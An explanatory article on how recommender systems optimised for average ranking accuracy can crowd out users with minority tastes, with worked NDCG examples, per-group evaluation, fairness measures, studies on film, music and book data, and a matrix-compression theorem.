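# Echo chambers and the crowding-out of minority users in recommender systems optimised for ranking accuracy

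## How recommendations are scored, and how an average hides a small group

A recommender system is software that scores items for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones in order. Shops, video feeds, music services and news sites all use them. Developers usually train these systems, and choose between versions, by how well the lists match what users went on to click, averaged over all users. That average can rise while the lists get worse for a small group with unusual tastes. If people in the group then click less, or leave, the next version has less data about them to learn from. A separate worry is that users who stay may read or watch a narrower range of things as the system keeps recommending what they already like.

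"Minority" here means a group that supplies a small share of the data and whose preferences differ from the majority's. It may or may not also be a demographic minority.

### From logged clicks to a ranked list

A recommender system starts with a log of who clicked, watched, liked or skipped what. Few people rate things explicitly, so most platforms treat this behaviour as evidence of preference. A model learns a scoring function from this log. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) defines the function as s(u, i, c), the expected value of showing item i to user u in context c. Context includes the time of day, the device and recent activity.

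A large platform has too many items to run its best model on all of them at every request, so it works in two stages. A fast retrieval model picks candidates, then a slower, more expressive ranking model scores them, and the system shows them from highest to lowest. An item that the retrieval model leaves out can't be shown, however well the ranking model would have scored it. People look mostly at the top of a list, and De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a tiny difference in score can become a large difference in visibility, even when every score is correct.

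Users respond to the list, their responses go into the log, and the developers retrain the model on it. This cycle is the feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that trains the next model. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, stress that once a recommender is running, nobody can easily tell which clicks reflect a user's own taste and which reflect what the system showed them.

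The most common way to compute scores from a log is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of users with similar histories. It uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In this toy version, a 1 means that the user has watched the film.

| User | Heist film | Space film | Spy film | Opera film | Silent film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
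| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Dan | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Eve | 1 | | | 1 | |
| Femi | 1 | | | 1 | 1 |

A simple rule scores an unseen film by adding up how many films each of its viewers has in common with the user. For Dan, the spy film gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the opera film 2 and the silent film 1, so the spy film ranks first, which seems right. For Eve, the space film gets 4, the spy film 3 and the silent film 2. The silent film ranks last even though Femi, whose history is closest to Eve's, watched it. Four people who share only the heist film with Eve outweigh Femi, who also shares the taste for opera.

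A stricter rule that used only the nearest neighbour would put the silent film first, but Eve's whole list would then depend on what Femi happened to watch. More elaborate methods vary in how well they handle this. The popular matrix-factorisation models, for example, compress the table into a few dimensions and can lose Eve's taste in the process. All of these methods have less data to draw on for Eve, who has one like-minded neighbour, than for Dan, who has three.

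### Precision, recall and NDCG

To test a model, developers hide part of each user's history, train on the rest, and check where the hidden items appear in the model's list of recommendations. Precision is the share of listed items that the user wanted. Recall is the share of wanted items that are on the list. If a list of ten contains two of the four films a user went on to watch, precision is 0.2 and recall is 0.5. Both stay the same if the two films move from the top of the list to the bottom.

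A ranking metric takes position into account. The usual one is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. It gives a relevant item at rank i a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1), adds up the credits, and divides the total by the largest total that any ordering could have reached. With a single relevant item the best possible total is 1, so the arithmetic is short:

- at rank 1 the score is 1/log₂(2) = 1
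- at rank 5 it is 1/log₂(6), about 0.39
- at rank 10 it is 1/log₂(11), about 0.29

If the two relevant items are at ranks 1 and 5, their credits sum to 1.39. In the ideal order, at ranks 1 and 2, they would sum to 1.63, so the score is 1.39 divided by 1.63, or 0.85. Developers often count only the first ten ranks and write the result as NDCG@10, so an item at rank 11 adds nothing to the score.

Typical scores vary widely between datasets. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026), NDCG@10 reached about 0.25 on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but never exceeded 0.002 on the shopping dataset Alibaba-iFashion. A score is therefore informative mainly when compared with other scores on the same dataset.

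### Accuracy, engagement and satisfaction

NDCG on hidden clicks measures how well a model predicts what users did under the system that was serving them at the time. Chaney and colleagues warn that this favours models resembling the old system. It also works against Eve, because if the old system never showed Eve the silent film, the film is unlikely to be among Eve's hidden clicks, and a new model that ranks it first will probably get no credit.

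Live feeds mostly rank by predicted engagement. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description of how the company ranks short videos, lists how long a person is likely to watch among the system's significant predictions. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the chance that someone will like a post or join a group. These predictions are about the next few seconds or minutes, and a model can make them very accurately even if users are not happy with what it shows them.

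The direct way to measure satisfaction, meaning whether users think a recommendation was good, is to ask them, but answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire responses as sparser than behavioural signals but of higher quality, and aims to train a ranking function on both. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that slightly more than half of the videos they flagged as true matches were not. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%. Meta reports that after it added this model to its ranking, the feed showed more niche content and fewer generic popular videos, and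 engagement also rose.

The company reported these figures about its own product, and a one-to-five rating given mid-scroll is still a quick reaction. Even so, the figures suggest that behavioural signals miss much of what people like, some of it niche. A fall in a group's NDCG is therefore evidence of worse service, but it doesn't directly measure the dissatisfaction that might make people leave.

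### How the average rises while a group loses everything

*Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023) describes the standard practice as computing the metric for each test request and taking the mean. Systems are then ranked by their means, and the one with the highest mean is judged best. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 900 with mainstream tastes and 100 without, and its developers are comparing a new model with the current one.

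| | 900 majority users | 100 minority users | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.370 |
| New model | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.378 |

The current average is (900 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.10)/1,000 = 0.370. The new one is (900 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.00)/1,000 = 0.378. The average improves by about 2%, and the change ships.

The minority's NDCG of 0.10 was poor, but it meant that some members still got items they wanted. A group would score 0.10 if about a quarter of its members had one wanted item at rank 5 and the rest had none on their lists. An NDCG of zero means that no one in the group has any wanted item in the ranks being scored.

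If the minority makes up a share p of users, the average score rises whenever (1 − p) times the majority's gain exceeds p times the minority's loss. At p = 0.1, each point the majority gains offsets a loss of nine points for the minority, so a majority gain of just over 0.011 would raise the average even if the minority's score fell from 0.1 to zero. At p = 0.01, each point the majority gains offsets a loss of 99 points for the minority.

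A significance test doesn't protect the small group, because it tests only whether the mean really rose, which it did. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that even a statistically significant gain may carry risks for some users, and that two systems with the same mean NDCG can treat people very differently. In this example, a model that gave all 1,000 users an NDCG of 0.37 would have the same mean as the current one.

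Li (2023) observes in the doctoral thesis *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* that training usually minimises an error averaged over all users, so the users who dominate the data also dominate the learning. Training can therefore produce the trade shown in the table without anyone choosing it, and the evaluation, which uses the same kind of average, then scores the result favourably.

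The numbers in the table are invented, and a fall to exactly zero is an extreme case, but the gap between groups also appears in real data. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, grouped users by the share of their history that came from the most popular fifth of items. That share was less than half for "niche" users, more than 85% for "blockbuster" users, and in between for "diverse" users. Across four models and two datasets, MovieLens and the business-review site Yelp, niche users consistently had the lowest NDCG. With one neural model they reached about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp, while diverse users reached about 0.7. Niche users also got the lists most skewed towards popular items relative to their own histories.

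The study was about privacy, and its models contained varying amounts of protective noise, so these are not the levels an ordinary system would show. Varying the noise is still a useful experiment. As Parsarad and Wagner reduced it, overall NDCG improved, which they attribute to popular items. Scores for unpopular items stayed low and barely moved, and niche users' scores levelled off early. Niche users missed out on a gain but were not made worse off, so the effect is milder than in the worked example, though the overall figure hides it too.

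### Four outcomes that people run together

In the new model's recommendations to the 100 minority users, items that the majority prefers displaced the items those users prefer. This is called crowding-out. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a game-theoretic analysis, defines it formally for majority and minority users who have no top item in common, though each minority user still likes at least one popular item. That last assumption is realistic, and it makes the problem harder to spot. When a minority user settles for a popular second choice, as Eve did with the heist film, the log entry is the same as an enthusiast's.

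Crowding-out can happen without a filter bubble, which is a narrow selection of content that the system shows to a user. The 100 minority users might be getting varied lists that include every kind of film except the kind they want.

In an echo chamber, repeated exposure to similar content or like-minded people reinforces a user's existing interests or views. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 articles and found that people writing about social media often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably. They instead use "filter bubble" for something that happens to an individual and "echo chamber" for a property of a group's environment.

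Homogenisation means that users' consumption becomes more alike, which can work directly against the echo chamber. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) shows this conflict with two measures. It places every item on a line according to its genre, so that each user's consumption has a mean and a variance. Inter-user diversity (how far apart users are) is the variance of the means across users, and intra-user diversity (how widely each user ranges) is the average of the individual variances. The filter-bubble effect is inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. Homogeneity is 1/√(inter² + intra²), which grows as both kinds of diversity shrink.

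In a population where half the users have a mean of −4 and half a mean of +4, each with a variance of 4, inter-user diversity is 16, the filter-bubble effect is 16/4 = 4, and homogeneity is about 0.06. If a recommender draws everyone towards the middle, to means of −1 and +1, and leaves each user's variance at 4, users become more alike. The filter-bubble effect falls to 0.25 and homogeneity rises to 0.24. If a different recommender pushes the halves out to −8 and +8 and narrows each user's variance to 1, the filter-bubble effect is 64 and homogeneity drops below 0.02. This second recommender has driven the two groups apart and narrowed what each user consumes, as one would expect from a pair of echo chambers, although consumption alone cannot show whether anyone's views have hardened.

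In their simulations, Anwar and colleagues found the first pattern. Recommenders built on past consumption weakened the filter-bubble effect but increased homogeneity, mostly by pulling niche users towards the mainstream. Someone who measured only filter bubbles would have seen an improvement and missed that niche users' consumption was becoming less distinctive.

The two patterns can coexist at different scales, since the members of each group may grow more alike as the groups separate. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the tyranny of the majority and the niche echo chamber may share a cause, over-exploitation, in which the system relies too heavily on what its model already predicts and tries too few alternatives. This mechanism is a conjecture, and platform experiments are needed to determine which of the outcomes a live service produces.

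### Two routes from a bad list to lasting harm

The first route is through data. Users who get irrelevant lists engage less, so they generate fewer log entries, and the next model has even less data to use when it scores items for them. De Pasquale and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop that reinforces the model's initial error. Everyone may still have an account, but the group's rows in the table fill up more slowly than other people's.

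The second route is that minority users leave. Li notes that poor recommendations could discourage non-mainstream users from using a system at all. If newcomers also tend to resemble the people already there, as De Pasquale and colleagues assume in one example, two groups that began at nearly equal size can gradually become very unequal, with only a small remnant of one left. Retention models are meant to estimate how strongly people's decision to stay depends on the quality of their recommendations.

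A group that is losing data still appears in the log with thin histories, so an analyst can find it there, but people who have left are missing from later logs. Users can disappear from test data even before they leave, because researchers often remove those with few interactions before evaluation. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, a bachelor's thesis by Winter (2025), cites a finding that the usual MovieLens threshold of 20 interactions can exclude up to 42% of users while keeping about 95% of the interactions. Low activity is different from unusual taste, but a minority user who has started to disengage may well have both.

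The average score also rises when minority users leave, even if no remaining user's list has improved. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 users, the average is 0.378 after the new model ships. If half of the minority users leave, the average over the remaining 950 users is 0.398. If the other half also leave, it is 0.420.

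## Measuring accuracy separately for each group

Analysts can compute the same metric separately for each group of users to find differences that don't show in the overall average. The results depend heavily on how they define the groups, and a gap between two groups can have several causes.

### From one average to a report by group

The analyst chooses the groups before looking at any results, computes a score for every test user, and averages the scores within each group. The report lists the overall average, each group's average and size, the gap between groups, and the score of the worst-served group. In the earlier example with 900 majority and 100 minority users, such a report would have shown the minority's score falling from 0.10 to zero alongside the small rise in the overall average.

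A small group's mean score needs an uncertainty range, because scores vary widely from one user to the next. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, tested seven recommenders on listening data from the music service Last.fm, and the standard deviation of NDCG@10 across users was about 0.21. A 95% range for a group's mean is roughly the mean plus or minus 1.96 × 0.21/√n, where n is the number of users in the group. That comes to ±0.004 for 10,000 users and ±0.04 for 100, so a 100-user group whose score moved from 0.10 to 0.08 may not have been served any worse. If the analyst scores the same users under two models, averaging each user's change usually gives a narrower range, because much of the variation between users cancels out.

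Noise also distorts the score of the worst-served group. If an analyst splits users into fifty groups of 100 that are all served equally well, the lowest-scoring group will still score about 0.05 below the average by chance. Choosing a few groups in advance avoids most of this problem, and so does measuring the worst group again on fresh data.

### Drawing the groups

Many studies group users by age, gender or country. People care about unequal service along these lines for its own sake, but measuring it requires the platform to know these attributes. Rampisela and colleagues note that they are often missing because of privacy or incomplete data. Researchers rely on a few public datasets in which users stated their own age. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) report in *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children* that one of the largest, a collection of Last.fm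 listening histories called LFM-2b, has been unavailable to the public since April 2024.

A platform that doesn't know which groups its users belong to has to ask them and explain what the answers are for. Those who decline to answer form a separate group that the report can't break down. Guessing gender or age from behaviour still requires consent, and it distorts the measurement. A model that infers gender from listening history sorts people by taste, so it will probably count a woman with typically male listening habits as a man.

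Demographic groups are also an imprecise way to find users with unusual tastes. When children are the minority group, that group includes a child who watches what most adults watch but not an adult who shares Eve's taste for opera and silent film.

Grouping by taste avoids this and requires only the platform's existing log. The usual approach is to measure how mainstream each user's history is, for example by the share of it that comes from the most popular fifth of items, as Parsarad and Wagner did. An alternative is to measure how much a user's history overlaps with other people's. The popularity share depends on activity as well as taste. The MovieLens dataset with a million ratings has 3,706 films, so its most popular fifth contains about 741. Anyone who has rated 1,500 films must have rated more films outside that fifth than in it, and counts as niche under Parsarad and Wagner's definition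 whatever their tastes are. The niche group also combines very different tastes, since a fan of silent film and a fan of low-budget horror may both belong to it without having any films in common. A new model could serve one of them better and the other worse without changing the group's average.

An analyst can run an ordinary model and define non-mainstream users as the ones it serves badly. This finds people who need better recommendations, but it can't show that unusual taste leads to bad service, because the analyst chose the users for being badly served.

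Level of activity is the easiest grouping to compute. It separates users with five clicks from users with five hundred, but it doesn't distinguish a newcomer from a long-standing user who is using the system less. It also depends on which users remain after the data is cleaned. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) started with about 2,500 children in Book-Crossing, a dataset of book readers. Removing users and books with fewer than five interactions left 266 children, or about one in ten, compared with one in five of the older users.

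### Fairness without groups

Measures of individual fairness don't divide users into groups. Rampisela and colleagues start from the principle that similar people should be treated similarly, which formally means that the difference between two users' accuracy scores should be no larger than the distance between their profiles. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness, multiplies the difference in each pair of users' scores by the similarity of their histories, then averages the results over all pairs. A high value means that users with similar histories get recommendations of very different quality.

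This needs no sensitive data, but it can miss crowding-out completely. In the 900/100 example, suppose everyone within a group gets the same score and the two groups have no items in common. There are then no differences within a group, and differences between the groups don't count because their similarity is zero. The measure is therefore zero under the current model, and it stays at zero when the new model removes the minority's last good recommendations.

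Rampisela and colleagues argue that a user with very specific tastes, for whom only a few items are relevant, can't expect the same score as someone who consumes only popular items. That is reasonable if the catalogue really has little to offer the first user, but not if it has many suitable items that the model ranks too low, because the lower score then reflects a failure of the model.

Two older measures ignore similarity. In the example, the standard deviation of scores across users rises from 0.09 to about 0.13, but it doesn't show who lost out. Envy-based measures estimate how much better off a user would be with someone else's list. They would be of little help to Eve, who has no use for Dan's list. In Rampisela and colleagues' experiments, a measure based on each user's greatest envy never exceeded 0.0052 on any dataset, too small a range to tell the models apart.

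### Gaps on film, music and book data

*The Demographics of Cool* (2017) found in real data that several collaborative-filtering algorithms were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups. This raised the algorithms' overall scores but gave the other groups no extra benefit. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared accuracy by age and gender on film and music data. It found differences on both datasets, but smaller groups did not always get worse recommendations. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) repeated the analysis and found gaps by age, gender and country. Its age bins had equal numbers of users, so bin size can't explain the gap by age.

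Other work looked at users with niche tastes. Abdollahpouri and colleagues studied films in 2019, and Kowald and colleagues applied their method to music in 2020. The measure common to both studies is popularity lift, not accuracy. It compares the average popularity of the items recommended to a user with that of the items in the user's history. If the films in a user's history were seen by 10% of users on average, and the recommended films by 30%, the lift is 200%. For a user whose history averages 30%, the same rise of 20 percentage points is a lift of only 67%, so the measure tends to give higher values for niche users.

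Abdollahpouri and colleagues, working on films, found that niche users got the largest lift, and another team found the same for books. Kowald and colleagues found no clear difference between groups. Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) reran all three studies in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*. They traced the disagreement largely to how each team had set up its tests, including which items the model could recommend to each user. With the same data and the same definition of popularity, some algorithms showed the bias under one set-up but not another. A claim that a recommender favours mainstream users is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test.

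Li's thesis, supervised by Urbano and Hanjalic, examined recommendation accuracy for non-mainstream users and argued that developers should try to raise accuracy for every user instead of raising the mean. Li also expected the accuracy gap between mainstream and non-mainstream users to widen over time. The thesis discusses people with unusual tastes together with less active people, since the model has less information about both. Grouping them makes sense for designing a remedy, but an analyst looking for causes has to keep them separate.

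The most detailed recent figures are for children, who make up a small share of the users in every public dataset that records age. In their first study, on LFM-2b, Ungruh and colleagues found that children got better recommendations than adults, although they had expected adult tastes to outweigh children's. They then repeated the study on data about films and books and on a second Last.fm dataset, MLHD. The table shows NDCG over the top 50 items for iALS, a widely used matrix-factorisation model. "Mainstream" means ages 17 to 29 in the music data and 18 to 49 elsewhere.

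| Dataset | Number of children | Children | Mainstream users | Older users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM-2b (music) | 1,215 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| MLHD (music) | 1,878 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| MovieLens (films) | 218 | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.302 |
| Book-Crossing (books) | 266 | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.060 |

Children did worse than mainstream users only on films. Their score on books was a third higher, but with 266 children the difference was not statistically significant, while a much smaller difference on MLHD was significant. Older users had the lowest score on three of the four datasets, even though they supplied about twice as much of the data as children on LFM-2b and more than five times as much on Book-Crossing. A group that supplies a small share of the data therefore doesn't necessarily get bad recommendations.

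Ungruh and colleagues think popularity explains the music results. Children on Last.fm listened to more popular songs than adults did, so a recommender that favours popular songs suits them. On films, children's histories were less mainstream than those of the main adult group, and their accuracy scores were lower. The explanation does not fit the results for books, where children read the least popular titles of any age group but had the highest accuracy score. The few children who passed the activity filter may have been unusually easy to predict.

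These scores measure agreement with past consumption. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Preference Is Not Enough* that this gives an incomplete picture of whether recommendations suit a child. Wang and Chen (2021), in *User Bias in Beyond-Accuracy Measurement of Recommendation Algorithms*, instead surveyed more than 11,000 users of a commercial platform, who rated the relevance, diversity and novelty of recommendations, among other qualities. They compared groups by age, gender and personality, and also had to examine whether some users give higher ratings than others, which could explain part of any gap in average satisfaction.

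In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when popular items get most of the ratings and most of the high ones. They converted each item's ratings to percentiles before training, which spread exposure more evenly over items across six algorithms and four datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. These exposure figures don't show whether users with niche tastes got better lists, although work on fairness to items is sometimes taken as evidence about users. The concentration of high ratings on popular items does affect how accuracy is measured for each group, because researchers often keep only high ratings as signs of preference, as Ungruh and colleagues did with MovieLens. If high ratings cluster on popular films, this step probably removes more of a niche user's history than of anyone else's.

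### Could thin or erratic histories explain the gap?

One objection to all of this is that some people are harder to predict. Any model has little information about a user with only five clicks, and it is hard to find a pattern in the history of someone who watches something different every night. If minority users have shorter or more erratic histories, they will get lower accuracy scores even when the training objective does not neglect them.

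*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* found that the strongest predictors of accuracy were how much people used the service and how popular their items were. Demographic groups often differ in both. *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain* (Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2021) found significant gaps in accuracy between 15,557 men, who had listened to 153 tracks each on average, and 4,415 women, who had listened to 101.

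Part of an accuracy gap between groups can come from the test itself. Melchiorre and colleagues hid a fifth of each test user's tracks, which is about 31 for a man with 153 tracks and 20 for a woman with 101. A recommender that picked tracks at random would find about 50% more hidden tracks for the man than for the woman. Since both users have more than ten hidden tracks, the man's expected NDCG@10 would also be about 50% higher, so there would be a gender gap even though the recommender had learned nothing about either user.

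But history length can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't predict accuracy consistently. It fits the MovieLens results reasonably well. Children had rated 123 films on average and older users 127, compared with 174 for the mainstream group, and accuracy was similar for the two small groups and lower than for the mainstream. In the MLHD music data, older users had the longest histories, counted in distinct songs, but the lowest accuracy. The niche users in the film study by Abdollahpouri and colleagues had rated more films than other users, so sparse data is a poor explanation for how recommenders treated them.

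Resampling can help to separate the causes. The analyst draws a random subset of the majority that is as large as the minority, retrains the model on the balanced data, and measures the gap again. Separately, the analyst cuts everyone's history to the same length, hiding the same number of items for each user, and then makes both changes together. Repeating each draw several times shows how much the result depends on which users happened to be in the subset. With invented numbers, the outcome might look like this:

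| Data used | Majority NDCG | Minority NDCG | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Equal numbers of users | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Equal history lengths | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Here each adjustment closes 0.06 of the gap, leaving 0.03 for other causes, such as erratic tastes or a model badly suited to the group. Equalising the numbers of users raised the minority's score from 0.25 to 0.27, even though the model had less data overall, which suggests that the majority's dominance in training had been lowering the minority's score. Equalising the history lengths only lowered the majority's score, which shows that longer histories had been helping the majority but gives no sign that the minority was being crowded out.

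Melchiorre and colleagues balanced their data differently, by duplicating women's histories in the training set until there was as much data from women as from men. Duplication gives a group more weight in training but adds no information about anyone's taste. The change slightly reduced the gender gap for various algorithms, but overall accuracy also fell a little, for instance from 0.301 to 0.292 for a nearest-neighbour model. Unequal weight therefore seems to have been only a small part of the problem in that dataset.

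Ungruh and colleagues trained models on children's data alone, which should have improved children's recommendations if adults had been crowding them out. A plain list of the most popular items did improve, and the children's NDCG on LFM-2b rose from 0.006 to 0.011. Personalised models mostly got worse. Under iALS, the children's score fell from 0.292 to 0.197 on MovieLens and from 0.106 to 0.034 on Book-Crossing. The iALS score didn't change on LFM-2b, but a graph-based model's score there dropped from 0.015 to 0.003.

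These results suggest that majority data can also help a minority. Adults evidently supply useful information about which films and books go together. However, removing the adults also removed nearly all of the training data, leaving only 218 of 5,949 users on MovieLens. Training on 218 randomly chosen users and testing on children would show how much of the drop came from having so little data.

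In data from a running service, some minority users may have short histories because the recommender served them badly and they clicked less. Equalising histories by cutting everyone else's to match then removes part of this harm from the measurement. An analyst can partly avoid this by using only each user's first weeks on the service, before the recommendations have had much time to affect how active they are. Even if short histories explain a gap entirely, the group is still getting worse recommendations. The remedy would then be to collect better data about these users, since giving the same few clicks more weight would probably not help much.

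### Equal scores can come from serving everyone worse

The gap between groups can shrink even when accuracy falls for both. Suppose a model scores 0.42 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority, and its replacement scores 0.25 for both. The gap is gone, but the score of the worst-served group has fallen from 0.30 to 0.25, which shows that the replacement is worse. The worst-group score can miss a loss to the majority, though. If the replacement scored 0.30 for both groups, there would be no gap and the worst-group score would be unchanged, but the majority would be worse off and the minority no better off. Of these three measures, only the overall average would show the loss.

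Measures that summarise inequality in one number are prone to the same error, and often nobody has checked for it. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, complains that researchers propose and adopt many fairness measures without working out which recommendations would score best. Recommendations that are equally useless to everyone get the best possible standard deviation. If every user's NDCG halves, the standard deviation also halves, and the system looks fairer. The Gini index doesn't change, because it depends on each user's share of the total.

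Rampisela and colleagues encountered this problem with QK-video, a sparse video-sharing dataset. The least accurate of their seven recommenders, an item-based nearest-neighbour model, recommended a relevant video to only about 4% of users.

| | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Average NDCG@10 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Standard deviation (lower is fairer) | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| Gini index (lower is fairer) | 0.973 | 0.912 |

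The least accurate of the seven models was the fairest by standard deviation but the least fair by the Gini index, since a handful of users had all the benefit. It was also the fairest by the NDCG versions of the paper's pairwise measure, because these use absolute differences in scores, which shrink when nearly everyone's score is close to zero.

The Gini index and the standard deviation disagreed on all four datasets. Rampisela and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy and by each fairness measure, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical and −1 when it is reversed. The correlation between the accuracy and fairness rankings was between 0.43 and 1 for the Gini index, and between −1 and −0.52 for the standard deviation. A team that chose its fairness measure after seeing the results could therefore present the same model as the fairest or the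 least fair.

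## Finding out why a model misses minority tastes

A low score for a group can have several causes, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. The model may have too little capacity to represent the group's tastes, or training may give those tastes too little weight. The log may also contain no record of them because the system never showed the relevant items. An analyst can test for each cause, and each needs a different remedy.

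### Compressing a table into a few patterns

Matrix-factorisation models replace the table of users and items with a small number of patterns. Each pattern gives every item a weight and every user a strength, and the product of the two is the pattern's contribution to that user's score for that item. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The squares of all the singular values add up to the sum of the table's squared entries, which for a table of ones and zeros is the number of ones.

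A low-rank approximation keeps the patterns with the largest singular values and drops the rest. Its rank is the number of patterns it keeps, and no other table of the same rank comes closer to the original in total squared error.

The earlier table of six users and five films contains 16 ones. Its strongest pattern has a singular value of 3.40, which when squared means it accounts for about 11.5 of the 16. This pattern weights the films in order of popularity: 1 for the heist film, 0.78 for the space film, 0.62 for the spy film, 0.22 for the opera film and 0.12 for the silent film. The second pattern, with a singular value of 1.87, has positive weights for the opera and silent films and negative weights for the space and spy films. Eve's scores for the three films she hasn't watched depend on how many patterns the model keeps.

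| Patterns kept | Space film | Spy film | Silent film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| All 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one pattern, the model recommends the space film to Eve, and with two it ranks the silent film first. With all four, it reproduces the log exactly, including the zeros for everything Eve hasn't watched, so it has nothing to recommend. Developers therefore have to compress the log, which removes the patterns with the least weight, usually those that few users share.

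On real data, unpopular items need far more patterns than popular ones. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, compressed the listening counts of 1,867 Last.fm users for 1,529 artists. Halving the error took 78 patterns on average for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. The overall average error falls quickly at first as patterns are added and then levels off, so a developer who uses it to choose the number of patterns will probably stop well before 455.

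Liu and colleagues also found that some of the leading patterns each described only one popular artist. Such a pattern reproduces who already listens to that artist but doesn't help predict who else might.

### A model in which the minority gets nothing it likes

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata prove when compression will completely remove a minority's tastes. They start from a table of true preferences, which they call a majority–minority matrix, where majority users like only majority items and minority users like only minority items.

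The recommender works from a compressed copy of the table that keeps only the patterns whose singular values are above a threshold α. Fedorova and colleagues call α the exploration limit because it reflects how much a platform can learn. A platform with little time or computing power has a high α and therefore a coarse copy. The recommender shows each user the item with the highest score in the copy, breaking ties in favour of the most popular.

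Their Theorem 3.1 requires a gap in singular values, with the majority's weakest pattern stronger than the minority's strongest. If α falls within this gap, the copy contains the majority's block intact and zeros everywhere else. Every majority user gets a favourite item, but every item scores zero for minority users, so the tie-break gives them a popular item that they don't like.

Suppose eight users like only item A and two like only item C, with every liked item rated 1. The first pattern has a singular value of √8, about 2.83, and the second has √2, about 1.41. If α is 1.6, the recommender keeps only the first pattern, and all ten users get A. Eight of the ten are satisfied, and the compressed table still accounts for 80% of the original.

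### Testing the assumptions

The gap is a strict requirement, because even the majority's weakest pattern must be stronger than the minority's strongest. Suppose that one of the eight majority users likes only item B. The singular values are then √7 for A, √2 for C and 1 for B, so there is no gap. With α at 1.2, the recommender keeps A and C and drops B, so it serves both minority users and fails a member of the majority. Whether a taste survives compression depends on how many people share it and how strongly they hold it. A real majority has many tastes, some of them rare, so compression is more likely to remove rare tastes from both groups than to keep all of the majority's tastes and drop all of the minority's.

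Completely separate tastes are also unrealistic. If the two fans of C also like A at 0.5, the second singular value falls from 1.41 to 1.36. The recommender still drops the second pattern and shows them A, which they now find tolerable. The overlap makes the recommendation less bad, but it also makes the minority's own taste slightly harder to detect, because part of their behaviour now fits the majority's pattern.

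Fedorova and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for overlapping tastes, in which minority users like some popular item but prefer an unpopular one. Majority users still get a favourite, while minority users get something popular instead of theirs. The conditions are very demanding. They can hold only if the total rating of every popular item exceeds that of every unpopular item by a factor of about 5.7 × n^1.5, where n is the number of items. For a catalogue of 1,000 items the factor is about 179,000, whereas real catalogues have items at every level of popularity in between. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the small example has the same outcome without meeting them. The theorem shows that crowding-out can occur when tastes overlap but gives little indication of how often it does.

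Two other simplifications matter less. The theorem covers a single recommendation, but Fedorova and colleagues extend it to lists no longer than the number of patterns in the majority's block. The model also assumes that the recommender compresses people's true preferences, so keeping more patterns can only help. But a real system compresses a log of clicks, and as Eve's scores show, keeping every pattern would leave it with no recommendations to make.

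### When majority users boost a minority item

Some users already try to correct such effects themselves. On TikTok, readers have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. The survey was small, and influencing someone's feed doesn't always mean helping a minority.

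In the model, a group of majority users pretends to like one minority item. If four of the eight fans of A also rate C at 0.9, the second singular value rises to about 1.66, just above α. The recommender then keeps both patterns and reproduces the table exactly. The four still rate A higher than C, so it recommends A to them, and it now recommends C to the two fans of C.

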